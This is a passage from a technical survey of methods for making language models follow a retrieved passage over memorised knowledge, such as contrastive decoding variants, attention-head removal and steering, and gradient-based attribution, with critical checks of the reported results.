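AdaCAD gets both cases right, although "Three" wins only narrowly. Its corrections are small because the divergence is rarely near 1. In the earlier calculation, where the logits were 6 and 3 without the passage and 5 and 4 with it, only a strength above 0.5 changed the answer. The divergence there is 0.07, so AdaCAD would still output "two".

Wang and colleagues tested four base models without instruction training: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Mistral 7B. The questions came from NQ-Swap and five datasets without artificial conflicts, including TabMWP, which asks school-level maths questions about tables. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models.

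| Decoding | NQ-Swap | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 76.6 | 42.0 |
| COIECD | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| AdaCAD | 66.9 | 60.7 |

Almost all of AdaCAD's overall gain came from NQ-Swap, where it achieved a little over half of CAD's improvement. On the other five sets, it avoided nearly all of CAD's losses but was only 0.2 points better than greedy decoding. On instruction-trained versions of the same models, the average change over all six sets ranged from a 1.0-point loss to a 2.9-point gain.

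AdaCAD's contrast strength, α_t, was higher when there was more conflict. Wang and colleagues averaged the highest α_t in each answer over questions and got 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, their test in which each passage states the model's own answer. On NQ-Synth, AdaCAD scored 86.4%, less than two points below greedy decoding.

Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3 for long answers such as summaries, because the divergence is low over the first few tokens, where the model tends to write generic openings. On TofuEval, a test of summaries of meetings and interviews on a given topic, AdaCAD raised Llama 3 70B's factual consistency score from 76.7 to 85.1, compared with 83.9 for CAD.

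### Adding the model's confidence

A divergence doesn't show whether the passage has made the model more certain or less. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, added two measures of certainty. Their conflict signal starts with the Rényi divergence of order ½, which gives more weight than JSD to differences among unlikely tokens:

D = −2 log Σ_v √( p_0(v)·p_c(v) )

They add the entropy gap, ΔH = H(p_0) − H(p_c), which is positive when the passage makes the model more certain. The peakedness m is the gap between the two highest probabilities in the contextual distribution. With σ as the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the remaining steps are

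s = σ(D + ΔH)

w = σ( 5 log m + log[(1 − s)/s] )

log q(y) = (1 − w)·log p_0(y) + w·log p_c(y) + constant

The formula for w doesn't match its description. Khandelwal and colleagues write that more conflict should push w towards 1, which favours the passage. But log[(1 − s)/s] equals −(D + ΔH), so more conflict lowers w.

A larger problem with the final formula is that w lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between the prior and contextual distributions, whereas CAD goes beyond the contextual one. If both distributions rank "Two" above "Three", every such blend does too. CoCoA as published would answer "Two" in the contradiction case whichever sign the conflict term has, so it can't correct the error CAD was designed to fix.

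CoCoA nevertheless has the best reported results of this group. On the same models and questions as AdaCAD, it averaged 82.2% on NQ-Swap and 67.2% on the five other sets. In an ablation with Llama 3 8B, even a fixed w of 0.5 scored 62.5% on NQ-Swap, against 47.8% for greedy decoding, although mixing in that much memory should make a model follow altered passages less. Either the software differs from the published formula, or the blend changes the form of the answers, for example by making them shorter, which affects exact match. When Tao and Agrawal ran CoCoA on an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, it beat ordinary decoding on NQ-Swap by only 2.4 points.

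Sui, Xu and colleagues, in *ECD*, argue that probabilities are a poor measure of confidence in the first place. A model can give a high probability to an outdated answer, and it can spread its probability over several correct ones. Logits of 10, 8 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 82, 80 and 77, yet Sui and colleagues regard the higher logits as stronger evidence. Their method, evidence-guided contrastive decoding, takes the 25 highest logits, sets any negative ones to zero and treats the results e_k as parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over probability distributions, and its parameters act like counts of past observations. With S as the sum of the e_k, K = 25 and ψ as the digamma function, it computes two kinds of uncertainty:

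relative uncertainty = −Σ_k (e_k/S)·[ψ(e_k + 1) − ψ(S + 1)]

absolute uncertainty = K / Σ_k (e_k + 1)

Their product is U. With U_0 for the prediction without the passage and U_c for the prediction with it, the output is

softmax[ z_0 + w(z_c − z_0) ], where w = U_0 / (U_0 + U_c)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 10, 8 and 5 without the passage and 82, 80 and 77 with it, w would be about 0.90, even though the passage had changed no probability. The method intends this, but its premise is doubtful because standard training rewards a language model only for its probabilities, and so gives the overall level of the logits no direct meaning.

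ECD did well when retrieval was poor. With the tenth-ranked search result as the passage, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 37.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly under ordinary decoding and 62.3% with ECD. It scored 61.6% without any passage, so ECD mostly restored what the model already knew. With passages known to contain the answer, ECD and ordinary decoding scored within about one point of each other on all three question sets. ECD's formula, like CoCoA's, can only blend the two predictions, and on NQ-Swap ECD roughly matched ordinary decoding and fell short of CAD.

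### Signals from inside the network

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, published in June, argue that conflict is concentrated in a few tokens of an answer, such as names and numbers. Their method computes three signals at each token:

Opposition = JSD(p_0 ‖ p_c), in natural logarithms

Shift = (1/10) · the average over all layers of ‖ĥ_c − ĥ_0‖

Noise = (1/5) · KL(p_mid ‖ p_last)

Here ĥ_c and ĥ_0 are the vectors of the newest token with and without the passage, scaled to length one, and Shift measures the distance between them. For Noise, the method converts the vectors of the middle and last layers into token probabilities, using only the stream with the passage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum Σ_v P(v) log[P(v)/Q(v)], and Noise is therefore high when the prediction changes a great deal in the second half of the network. The method caps Shift and Noise at 1, and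 the strength in CAD's formula is

α_t = max( 0.1, 1.5·(0.5·Opposition + 0.3·Shift + 0.2·Noise) )

Yu and colleagues set the three inner weights based on how much each signal varied across 2,000 examples from each test, without looking at the answers.

The researchers tested the method on NQ-Swap and on counterfactual versions of PopQA and TriviaQA. For the counterfactual versions, they had GPT-4 rewrite the answer in each passage and kept only questions that the model could answer from memory. Each test had 8,000 questions, as did a control with ordinary passages. The table gives the exact-match scores of Llama 3 8B on prompts with a passage.

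| Decoding | NQ-Swap | PopQA, altered | TriviaQA, altered | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.2 | 72.9 | 70.5 | 82.2 |
| CAD | 81.6 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| AdaCAD | 84.2 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| FIDES | 88.2 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 91.3 |

To test whether the strength α_t rises on answer tokens, Yu and colleagues grouped the tokens that Llama 3 8B generated on NQ-Swap. The average α_t was 0.842 on the 268 answer tokens, 0.315 on other numbers and names, and 0.252 on the 860 function words, such as "the" and "of". The AUROC for separating answer tokens from all others by α_t was 0.923, meaning that a randomly chosen answer token had a higher α_t than a randomly chosen other token about 92% of the time.

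The result supports the idea that a passage changes predictions most at the answer. It doesn't show that FIDES detects conflict, because every passage in NQ-Swap conflicts with the original answer. A passage that confirms an uncertain guess would also change the prediction at the answer.

Some of the published numbers for FIDES are inconsistent. On answer tokens, the average Opposition was 0.583 and the average Shift was 0.083. Even with Noise at its maximum of 1, the formula gives an average α_t of at most about 0.77, not the reported 0.842. On function words, Opposition and Shift together contribute only about 0.02, so most of the reported average α_t of 0.252 must come from Noise, which doesn't involve a comparison with the model's memory. The group averages imply a mean α_t of about 0.34 over all tokens on NQ-Swap, yet the reported mean for the same model on ordinary passages is 0.51.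 If both figures are right, FIDES applied more contrast where there was less conflict. Its gains need independent replication before they can be given much weight.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, trained a small classifier to predict conflict from how each attention head divides its attention between the context and the answer generated so far. Their method uses greedy decoding when the classifier predicts no conflict, and contrastive decoding with a variable strength otherwise. On six question sets, Llama 3 8B averaged 67.7% with greedy decoding, 71.0% with AdaCAD and 77.1% with this method. Unlike the other methods, it needs examples labelled as conflicting or not.

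### Choosing one prediction instead of adjusting it

A small contrast can still change an answer that was right. No-Worse CAD, the method of Tao and Agrawal, therefore usually copies one of the two predictions without adjusting it. At each token, it uses

- z_0, if JSD(p_0 ‖ p_c) ≤ 0.3 and the top token in p_0 leads the next by at least 0.30
- otherwise z_c, if the top token in p_c leads the next by at least 0.05
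- otherwise the output of a contrastive decoder, CoCoA by default

Tao and Agrawal added the condition on the lead in p_0 because a low divergence alone doesn't make a step safe. The two distributions can be similar because the model is equally unsure in both. If the first rule applies at every token, greedy decoding gives the same answer the model would give without a passage.

In the agreement case, the first rule keeps A. It also applies in the contradiction case, because the divergence is 0.14 and "Two" leads by at least 0.65 in the prior distribution. No-Worse CAD therefore gives the memorised answer there, which is a drawback of setting a threshold that moderate conflicts don't reach.

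Tao and Agrawal built a test of 900 questions in three equal groups. In the first, the model knew the answer and the passage restated it. In the second, the model knew the answer but the passage mentioned something similar and wrong, such as a nearby year. In the third, the model was wrong without the passage and right with it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.5% with No-Worse CAD, 71.7% with AdaCAD and 46.6% with CAD. Tao and Agrawal chose the thresholds for No-Worse CAD on these same questions, which favours it, but with unchanged thresholds it also beat AdaCAD by 8 to 9 points on two other models.

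The broader results depend heavily on how answers are scored. Over ten question sets, No-Worse CAD raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact match from 45.9% with ordinary decoding to 59.4%. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether the same answers were right in meaning, the score rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%. The two other models gained at least 10 points in exact match, but only 1.2 and 3.9 points when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Most of the exact-match improvement therefore came from answers that matched the reference wording more closely.

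The contrastive decoder supplied only 1% to 2% of the tokens. In a smaller test, with 100 questions from each of four sets, removing it changed no score by more than one point. Tao and Agrawal conclude that choosing between memory and passage matters more than mixing them. But in that test the full method always scored within two points of ordinary decoding with the passage, so there was little gain to attribute to either choosing or mixing.

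### Raising the words of the passage

Context-fidelity boosting, introduced by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, leaves the prior distribution out of the final score. The idea comes from watermarking, in which a program slightly raises the scores of certain tokens so that software can later recognise the text. Here the program raises the scores of the tokens that occur in the passage:

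z(y) = z_c(y) + Δ(y) if y occurs in the passage, and z_c(y) otherwise

The simplest version adds the same fixed amount δ to all of these tokens. The context-aware version sets the amount once for each question from the divergence D between the predictions with and without the passage:

Δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min)·D

The token-aware version multiplies this boost by a relevance score for each token. The score is 0.6 times the attention the token receives in the passage plus 0.4 times its average similarity to the passage's other tokens. The method divides the scores by their mean so that the average boost stays the same.

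If the passage contains "Three" but not "Two", a boost above 0.22 corrects the contradiction case. In the agreement case, the passage contains both A and B, so an equal boost leaves A ahead. But the method can't help when the passage implies the answer without stating it. In Shi and colleagues' example, the model has to count the years Argentina won, and the document may not contain the word "three".

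The experiments show the same limit. On NQ-Synth, where passage and memory agree, the token-aware version gave Llama 3 8B 73.4% accuracy, against 66.8% for CAD and 48.4% for AdaCAD. On NQ-Swap, it reached 32.4%, far below AdaCAD's 86.5%. For one-sentence news summaries, the context-aware version scored 66.9 on FactKB, against 45.8 for CAD. Three annotators also rated the token-aware version's answers and summaries more faithful than AdaCAD's, at 4.31 against 4.03 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues didn't include ordinary decoding in these comparisons, so the results don't show how much boosting improves on it.

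Adapting the boost to the divergence made almost no difference to question-answering accuracy. Across three models and both tests, the fixed and context-aware versions never differed by more than 0.1 points.

### What a divergence can and can't show

All these signals measure how far two predictions differ, how sure the model is of one of them, or both, but none measures which source is right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so swapping the prior and contextual distributions gives the same number. AdaCAD keeps CAD's formula, which always moves the prediction away from memory, and uses the divergence only to set how far.

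The size of the divergence doesn't reliably separate conflict from agreement either. The passage contradicts memory in the calculation with logits and confirms it in the agreement case, but the divergence is 0.072 in both. AdaCAD therefore uses the same strength for both, although only the first needs a correction.

In one of Tao and Agrawal's examples, a model without a passage correctly dated the normalisation of relations between the United States and China to 1 January 1979. The passage it was then given mentioned a major announcement in 1978, which was true but didn't answer the question. Ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all changed the answer to 1978, while No-Worse CAD kept the correct date.

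Confidence signals have the same limit, because a model can be sure of a false statement it has just read. NQ-Swap can't reveal this weakness, since it gives credit for repeating the altered passage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can follow wrong evidence. In one of their test items, the edited passage gives helium the atomic number 1, and the scoring counts "helium" as the correct answer.

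## The case for changing attention instead of the output

The methods described so far adjust the next-token distribution after the network has computed it. Other researchers argue for intervening earlier, because they think the network has usually already found the passage's answer, but the memorised answer overrides it before the output. If so, changing how attention moves information should address the cause of the error, often without running a second prompt for comparison.

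Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, examined cases where a model answered wrongly even though the passage contained the right answer. The correct first token ranked second to fourth in 43% of these cases and in the top ten in 66%. When it ranked second to fourth, its probability was on average only 0.14 below that of the top-ranked token.

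When the passage's answer narrowly loses at the output, the output probabilities don't show where in the network it lost. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the components that carry the answer in Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3. They replaced a component's output with its output on a prompt about an unrelated subject and measured how far the answer's probability fell. When the models answered from the passage, about 10 attention heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. When they answered from memory, more than 30 heads were needed to account for it, few of them from the first group, and the feed-forward layers mattered more. One head in the first group attended sharply to the answer's words in the passage even when the model answered from memory.

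Basu and colleagues then increased the attention paid to the answer in the passage in a few layers, and 92% of the answers from memory changed to the passage's answer. Replacing the outputs of the main feed-forward layers with their averages changed 68%. Increasing attention can therefore override memory, but the test conditions were unusual. To make the models answer from memory, they had replaced the answer in the passage with something out of place, such as a dash. They also knew where the answer was, which a working system does not. Their practical version finds the sentence that one attention head attends to most and adds it to the prompt, which raised accuracy on three question sets by up to 9%.

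### Removing memory heads

The best-known method of this kind comes from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024). They gave the model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", then asked for the capital of France, using only countries whose capital the model knew. To trace the two answers, they set attention weights to zero so that the prompt's last token could not attend to a chosen word. In GPT-2 XL, the last token collected information about the question first and the answer later, in the middle and late layers. Blocking its attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking its attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely. The memorised answer therefore seems to come from the country's name and the false answer from the city's name, with different heads carrying each to the last token.

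Jin and colleagues scored each head by path patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on an altered prompt and holds other components fixed. Finding the heads that support the passage's answer takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a prompt in which a placeholder for an unknown word replaces "Rome", and save the outputs again.
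3. Run it on the original prompt with every head fixed to its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

The score is the amount by which the passage's answer loses ground, averaged over many prompts:

S = [p(Rome) − p(Paris)] in step 1 − [p(Rome) − p(Paris)] in step 3

Suppose "Rome" and "Paris" have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 in step 1, and 0.25 and 0.60 in step 3. The score is −0.10 − (−0.35) = 0.25, so the head supports the passage's answer. A head with a negative score works against it. To find memory heads, the method hides the country's name instead of the city's.

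The PH3 method ranks the heads by score and sets the outputs of the most harmful ones to zero. It removes heads that work against the passage's answer to make a model follow the passage, or heads that work against the memorised answer to make it rely on memory. Removing about 5% of the heads, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

Jin and colleagues tested PH3, which removes attention heads, on eight older models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. On questions about capitals, PH3 raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% when used to strengthen memory, and the share from the passage from 50.3% to 88.8% when used to strengthen the passage. CAD raised the share from the passage to 77.7%. An instruction to use the context and ignore memory raised it to 85.3%, and combining that instruction with PH3 raised it to 98.4%. An instruction to rely on memory cut the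 share of answers from memory to 20.8%. The advantage of removing heads over prompting was therefore much larger for strengthening memory than for strengthening the passage.

Jin and colleagues also gave three of the models 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages. The reported average gain of 6.2 points in recall corresponds to PH3 combined with an instruction. PH3 alone gained 4.8 points and the instruction alone 2.4. They did not measure how removing heads affects a model's other abilities.

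### When one head serves both sources

PH3 assumes that a head keeps its role from one prompt to the next. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the role can depend on how the prompt presents the false fact. They compared substituted conflicts, in which a single sentence states the false fact, with coherent conflicts, in which a paragraph elaborates on it. In Gemma 2B, they picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the passage's answer in substituted conflicts, which makes them memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition. In coherent conflicts, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead, by 0.17 for one and 0.13 for the other.

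Removing more heads also did not always work better. In coherent conflicts, removing the most useful head raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute both findings to what they call superposition, meaning that the same head can support either source depending on the input it receives from earlier layers.

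Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), tries to allow for this. It selects heads using only four examples, each presented without a conflict, with a substituted conflict and with a coherent one. It scales each head's output up and down and measures the change in the probability of the wanted answer. Any head that lowers this probability in one of the three forms drops out, and the method keeps the best 5 or 10 heads for scaling up and the same number for scaling down. During generation, the model runs twice on the same prompt. The first run saves the chosen heads' outputs. In the second, each chosen head's output h becomes

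h + β · h_saved

where β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken.

Li and colleagues justify the second run with a small theoretical model that has one attention head in each of two layers. Normally, the first head helps the second copy a word from the prompt. Removing the first head makes the second recall a stored fact instead, so removing both deletes the memorised answer that the method was meant to recover. JuICE subtracts the copied word that the second head produced in the first run, which leaves the recalled fact in place.

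The main comparison with PH3 is about strengthening memory. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered with the true fact when given a false passage, averaged over six kinds of facts, such as capitals, athletes' sports and book authors. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only capitals, with 200 examples for PH3.

| Model | Substituted: no change | PH3 | JuICE | Coherent: no change | PH3 | JuICE |
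|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11.3 | 41.1 | 75.3 | 0.2 | 42.4 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 0.2 | 54.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.0 | 78.1 | 84.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 84.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 29.0 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 1.8 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 31.8 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 14.1 | 64.5 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 63.5 |

In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, PH3 came within about six points of JuICE on substituted conflicts. On coherent conflicts, JuICE was about 30 points better on average over all six models. Most of that gap remained without JuICE's second run. A version that scaled the same heads in a single run averaged 59.4% on coherent conflicts, against 40.3% for PH3 and 70.2% for the full method.

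PH3 may also have been at a disadvantage. Jin and colleagues removed between 1% and 15% of the heads, but Li and colleagues describe the same values as numbers of heads. If Li and colleagues ran it that way, PH3 could remove at most 15 of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads, whereas 5% would be about 50.

The evidence for making models follow the passage is weaker. Li and colleagues used five tests: four parts of MemoTrap, and NQ-Swap. JuICE averaged 59.7% over the six models, compared with 52.7% for PH3 and 47.2% for CAD. But they had selected the heads on MemoTrap's proverb endings, one of the five tests, where Gemma's score rose from 26.5% to 74.6%. On NQ-Swap, the only test with retrieved documents, CAD averaged 40.1%, JuICE 35.6%, PH3 31.7% and ordinary decoding 22.3%.

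The two directions, copying from the prompt and recalling from memory, also seem to differ inside the network. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors when a sentence was irrelevant to the question and when it was relevant. They then added a multiple of this difference at chosen words in the prompt. Making a model copy a word took a multiple of 3 and worked at several positions, while making it recall the true fact took a multiple of 30 and worked only at the false answer. The paper's title calls copying "easier" in this sense, but peak success rates were higher for recall. On PopQA, Gemma 2 2B reached 66% for recall and 34% for copying. In the copying test, the sentence mentioned a name without answering the question, so the result is weak evidence about following a useful passage.

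### Using attention to decide which words to boost

Huang and colleagues leave the heads unchanged and use their attention as a signal. The signal starts from the attention ratio, which is a passage token's share of the attention that a head gives to the whole passage:

r_j = a_j / Σ_{i in passage} a_i

If a head gives 2% of its attention to "three" and 5% to the whole passage, the ratio for "three" is 0.4. Dividing by the passage total reduces the effect of attention to punctuation and template text outside the passage, which can be large and uninformative.

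Their method, dynamic attention-guided context decoding (DAGCD), does the following at each step:

- A logistic regression classifier takes each passage token's ratios in ten informative heads and decides whether the model is using that token.
- Each token in use gets a weighted average of its ratios, and the others get zero. Scaling these values to add up to one gives the utilisation distribution u.
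- The method adds a boost to the model's probabilities, p′(y) = p(y) + α · H · u(y), but only for the ten most probable tokens. H is the entropy of the distribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues set α to 2 for base models and 4 for instruction-trained ones. In the invented contradiction case, "Two" has a probability of 0.50 and "Three" 0.40. With H = 0.2, u = 0.9 for "Three" and α = 2, "Three" rises by 0.36 to 0.76, which puts it ahead of "Two". The method needs only one stream, but like context-fidelity boosting, it can only raise words that occur in the passage.

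The classifier's AUROC averaged above 0.99 on question sets it wasn't trained on, and stayed above 0.96 with only 100 labelled examples. But its training data came from questions that the model got wrong without the passage and right with it. High accuracy on such examples shows that attention identifies the word a model is about to copy, but not that it identifies the right word when the model is about to answer from memory, which is the case the method is meant to correct.

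Across seven question sets, DAGCD raised the average exact match of three base models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families from 46.5% with greedy decoding to 54.6%. Their instruction-trained versions improved only from 58.2% to 59.6%. On NQ-Swap alone, the base models gained 21 points and the instruction-trained versions gained 3. DAGCD also beat CAD, but that comparison is doubtful because CAD raised Llama 2 7B's NQ-Swap score only from 36.0% to 36.1% in these tests, whereas Wang and colleagues had found gains of about 23 points with base models of similar size.

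### Contrasting a model with an impaired copy of itself

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) combines contrastive decoding with work on retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from earlier in the prompt. To find these heads, the researchers hid a sentence in a long text, asked about it, and counted how often each head attended to the right word as the model copied it. The method then runs the model twice on the same full prompt, once normally and once with the output of the top retrieval heads set to zero. The second prediction replaces the prior distribution in CAD's formula. CAD removes the passage from the prompt, while DeCoRe keeps it and impairs the model's ability to copy from it. The contrast strength α is the entropy of the normal prediction, so the correction is larger when that prediction is less certain. With the probabilities from the two invented cases,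 α would be about 0.94 for the contradiction and 0.52 for the agreement.

On NQ-Swap, where the aim was to follow the passage, DeCoRe raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 60.6% to 66.1%, but CAD raised it to 74.2%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, DeCoRe gained 3.7 points and CAD gained 8.6. DeCoRe probably gains less because a model without its best copying heads can still use much of the passage through other heads, so the two predictions differ less than they do under CAD. DeCoRe was slightly better on Natural Questions with a supporting document, at 70.7% against 69.8% for CAD and 69.7% for ordinary decoding. It also works on prompts with no passage to remove. On MemoTrap, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 64.4% to 74.9%. However, on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as a minimum length, it lowered the share of prompts with which the same model fully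 complied from 70.2% to 68.4%.

### Steering attention towards chosen text

Other methods change the attention weights. A user or program marks a span of the prompt, and the method alters the span's scores before each head turns them into attention weights with softmax. Adding a constant c to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^c before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

PASTA, from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), lowers the attention score of every token outside the marked span by adding log α, where α is below 1. It does this only in selected heads, which it finds by steering each head separately on several small sets of tasks and keeping those that rank near the top on all of them. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that this search took about two hours in its tests. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), works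 in every head but acts only when the span's share of attention, ψ, is below a target. It then adds log(ψ_target/ψ) to the scores inside the span. InstaBoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), adds the same constant B to the span's scores in every head.

The table shows the effect in two heads, one giving the span 10% of its attention and the other 50%. The settings are illustrative.

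| Method | Setting | Share of 10% becomes | Share of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, in a selected head | α = 0.1 | 53% | 91% |
| SpotLight | target 30% | 25% | 50% |
| InstaBoost | B = 1.1 | 25% | 75% |

SpotLight's formula always falls short of its target, because rescaling reverses part of the increase. Even so, *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reimplemented SpotLight and found that the recommended target of 0.3 degraded results badly, so its experiments used 0.1. Guardieiro and colleagues attribute such failures to a trade-off in which extra attention to one part of the prompt reduces the weight of everything else, including details the model needs to answer. Boosting a long passage could therefore reduce the influence of the question itself.

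Most tests of these methods concern instructions, not passages. Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three on 15 tasks in areas such as emotion, persona, toxicity and jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safety rules). For question answering, *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) removes the need for a person to mark the text. The model first names the key sentence in the passage, a program matches it to the original wording, and PASTA steers attention to it while the model answers. But if memory misleads the model when it chooses the sentence, steering would reinforce the mistake.

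### Whether heads keep their roles

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues cited the finding that attention heads switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, and concluded that intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably. They did not test heads in their own work. They argue that a model's preference for memory or the passage is unstable, since it shifted with the wording of the question. Post-training also had inconsistent effects. Across six kinds of facts, it raised the share of memorised answers by 21 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3.

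Another study from the same month supports the view that attention heads have stable roles. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B. When given a one-sentence false statement, the base models adopted it 65% to 87% of the time and the instruction-trained ones 22% to 37%. Yet eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after training, and only two or three heads per family switched between supporting memory and supporting the passage.

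Pandere and colleagues also amplified or suppressed the heads they had identified, and all 36 interventions, six in each of six models, moved the answers in the predicted direction. Suppressing five context heads cut the base models' use of the passage by 31 to 83 points, while suppressing five randomly chosen late heads changed almost nothing. Suppressing five memory heads raised use of the passage by only 4 to 25 points. A method for making models follow passages might therefore gain more from amplifying context heads than from suppressing memory heads.

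These results show that heads keep their roles when a model is trained further. They do not address the objection from Li and colleagues, who compared the same model under two forms of conflict. Pandere and colleagues repeated their search with coherent passages and again found that base and trained models shared at least eight of the top ten heads. But they did not report whether the same heads matter for a single false sentence and for a coherent passage.

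JuICE keeps only the heads that help under every form of conflict. Li and colleagues tested the chosen heads on randomly reworded prompts, using them to strengthen the model's reliance on memory. With the rewording, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.8% on substituted conflicts and from 84.7% to 70.7% on coherent ones. Accuracy on the reworded prompts was below 2% without the method, so the heads still worked, though less well.

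The most direct evidence on following the passage comes from Jin and colleagues, who selected heads using one-sentence statements and then tested them on statements that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short documents. Across the eight models, PH3 raised the share of answers taken from the document from about 40% to 69%, while CAD raised it to 60%. The heads transferred unevenly, with GPT-J reaching 98% and Pythia 12B falling from 35% to 33%.

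## The case for locating memory with gradients and activations

Finding a memory head by path patching takes a separate experiment for each head. Feed-forward layers, where memorised facts are probably stored, have far more parts to test. Even BERT, a small language model from 2018, has 36,864 neurons, the values a feed-forward layer computes between its two matrices. To find the source of a memorised answer in these layers, researchers therefore use measurements that score many parts at once.

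### From gradients to integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. One backward pass, a calculation that runs from the network's output back to its input, gives the gradients for all its neurons. Attribution methods use these gradients to estimate how much each part of the network contributed to an output.

A plain gradient can mislead when the output has little room left to change. Suppose the probability of the passage's answer depends on two neurons, a and b:

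p = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 3a − b))

With the question alone, neurons a and b are both 0 and p is 0.05. With the passage, a = 2, b = 1 and p is 0.98. The gradients of p are then only 0.053 for a and 0.018 for b, because p is already close to 1. Yet the two neurons together raised p by 0.93.

Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual values x:

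IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + s(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ds

In the example, a scores 0.80 and b scores 0.13, which add up to the full change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls this property completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a few points on the line. With 20 points, the total in this example is within 0.01 of the exact value.

Integrated gradients also gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Several proofs identify it as the only method with a given set of such properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The scores also depend on the baseline, because they explain only how the output differs from its value there. With a baseline of a = 1 and b = 1, b would score zero and a only 0.25.

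### Tracing an answer to words in the passage

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used gradients to find the words in retrieved documents that an answer came from. Their method, MIRAGE, explains an answer after the model has written it, in two steps:

1. For each answer token, it computes the KL divergence between the contextual and prior distributions. It keeps the tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.
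2. For each token y that it keeps, it finds the token y′ that the model would have written there without the documents. It then scores every document token j by the length of a gradient, ‖∂[p(y) − p(y′)]/∂e_j‖, where e_j is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input. It keeps the top 5%.

The second step computes both probabilities with the documents in the prompt. If a model had answered "three" to the question about Argentina, this step would find the words in the document that most affect the gap between the probabilities of "three" and "two". Without the subtraction, words that merely make the answer likely to be a number would also score highly.

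Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgements of whether a document supported an answer, using 1,144 examples in five languages. MIRAGE matched the human judgements 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% with a threshold tuned on 142 labelled examples. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched them 84.2% of the time when the researchers translated everything into English, and 68.0% without translation.

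On longer answers, MIRAGE had a higher F1 score for citations than asking the model to cite its own sources, with 45.6 against 30.6 for Zephyr 7B but only 27.6 against 26.0 for Llama 2 7B. These scores are less reliable, because the same 11-billion-parameter model served as the judge. In one case it accepted a document about cancelling an alarm with a code as support for the claim that the code prevents false alarms.

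MIRAGE can't show why a model ignored its passage. If the model answers from memory, its predictions are often nearly the same with and without the passage, so MIRAGE's first step finds few meaningful tokens to trace.

### Masking the words that cause the conflict

A program could also use attribution scores to correct the model's answer. It would score every word in the prompt, hide the words that most support the memorised answer, for instance by setting their embeddings to zero, and run the model again.

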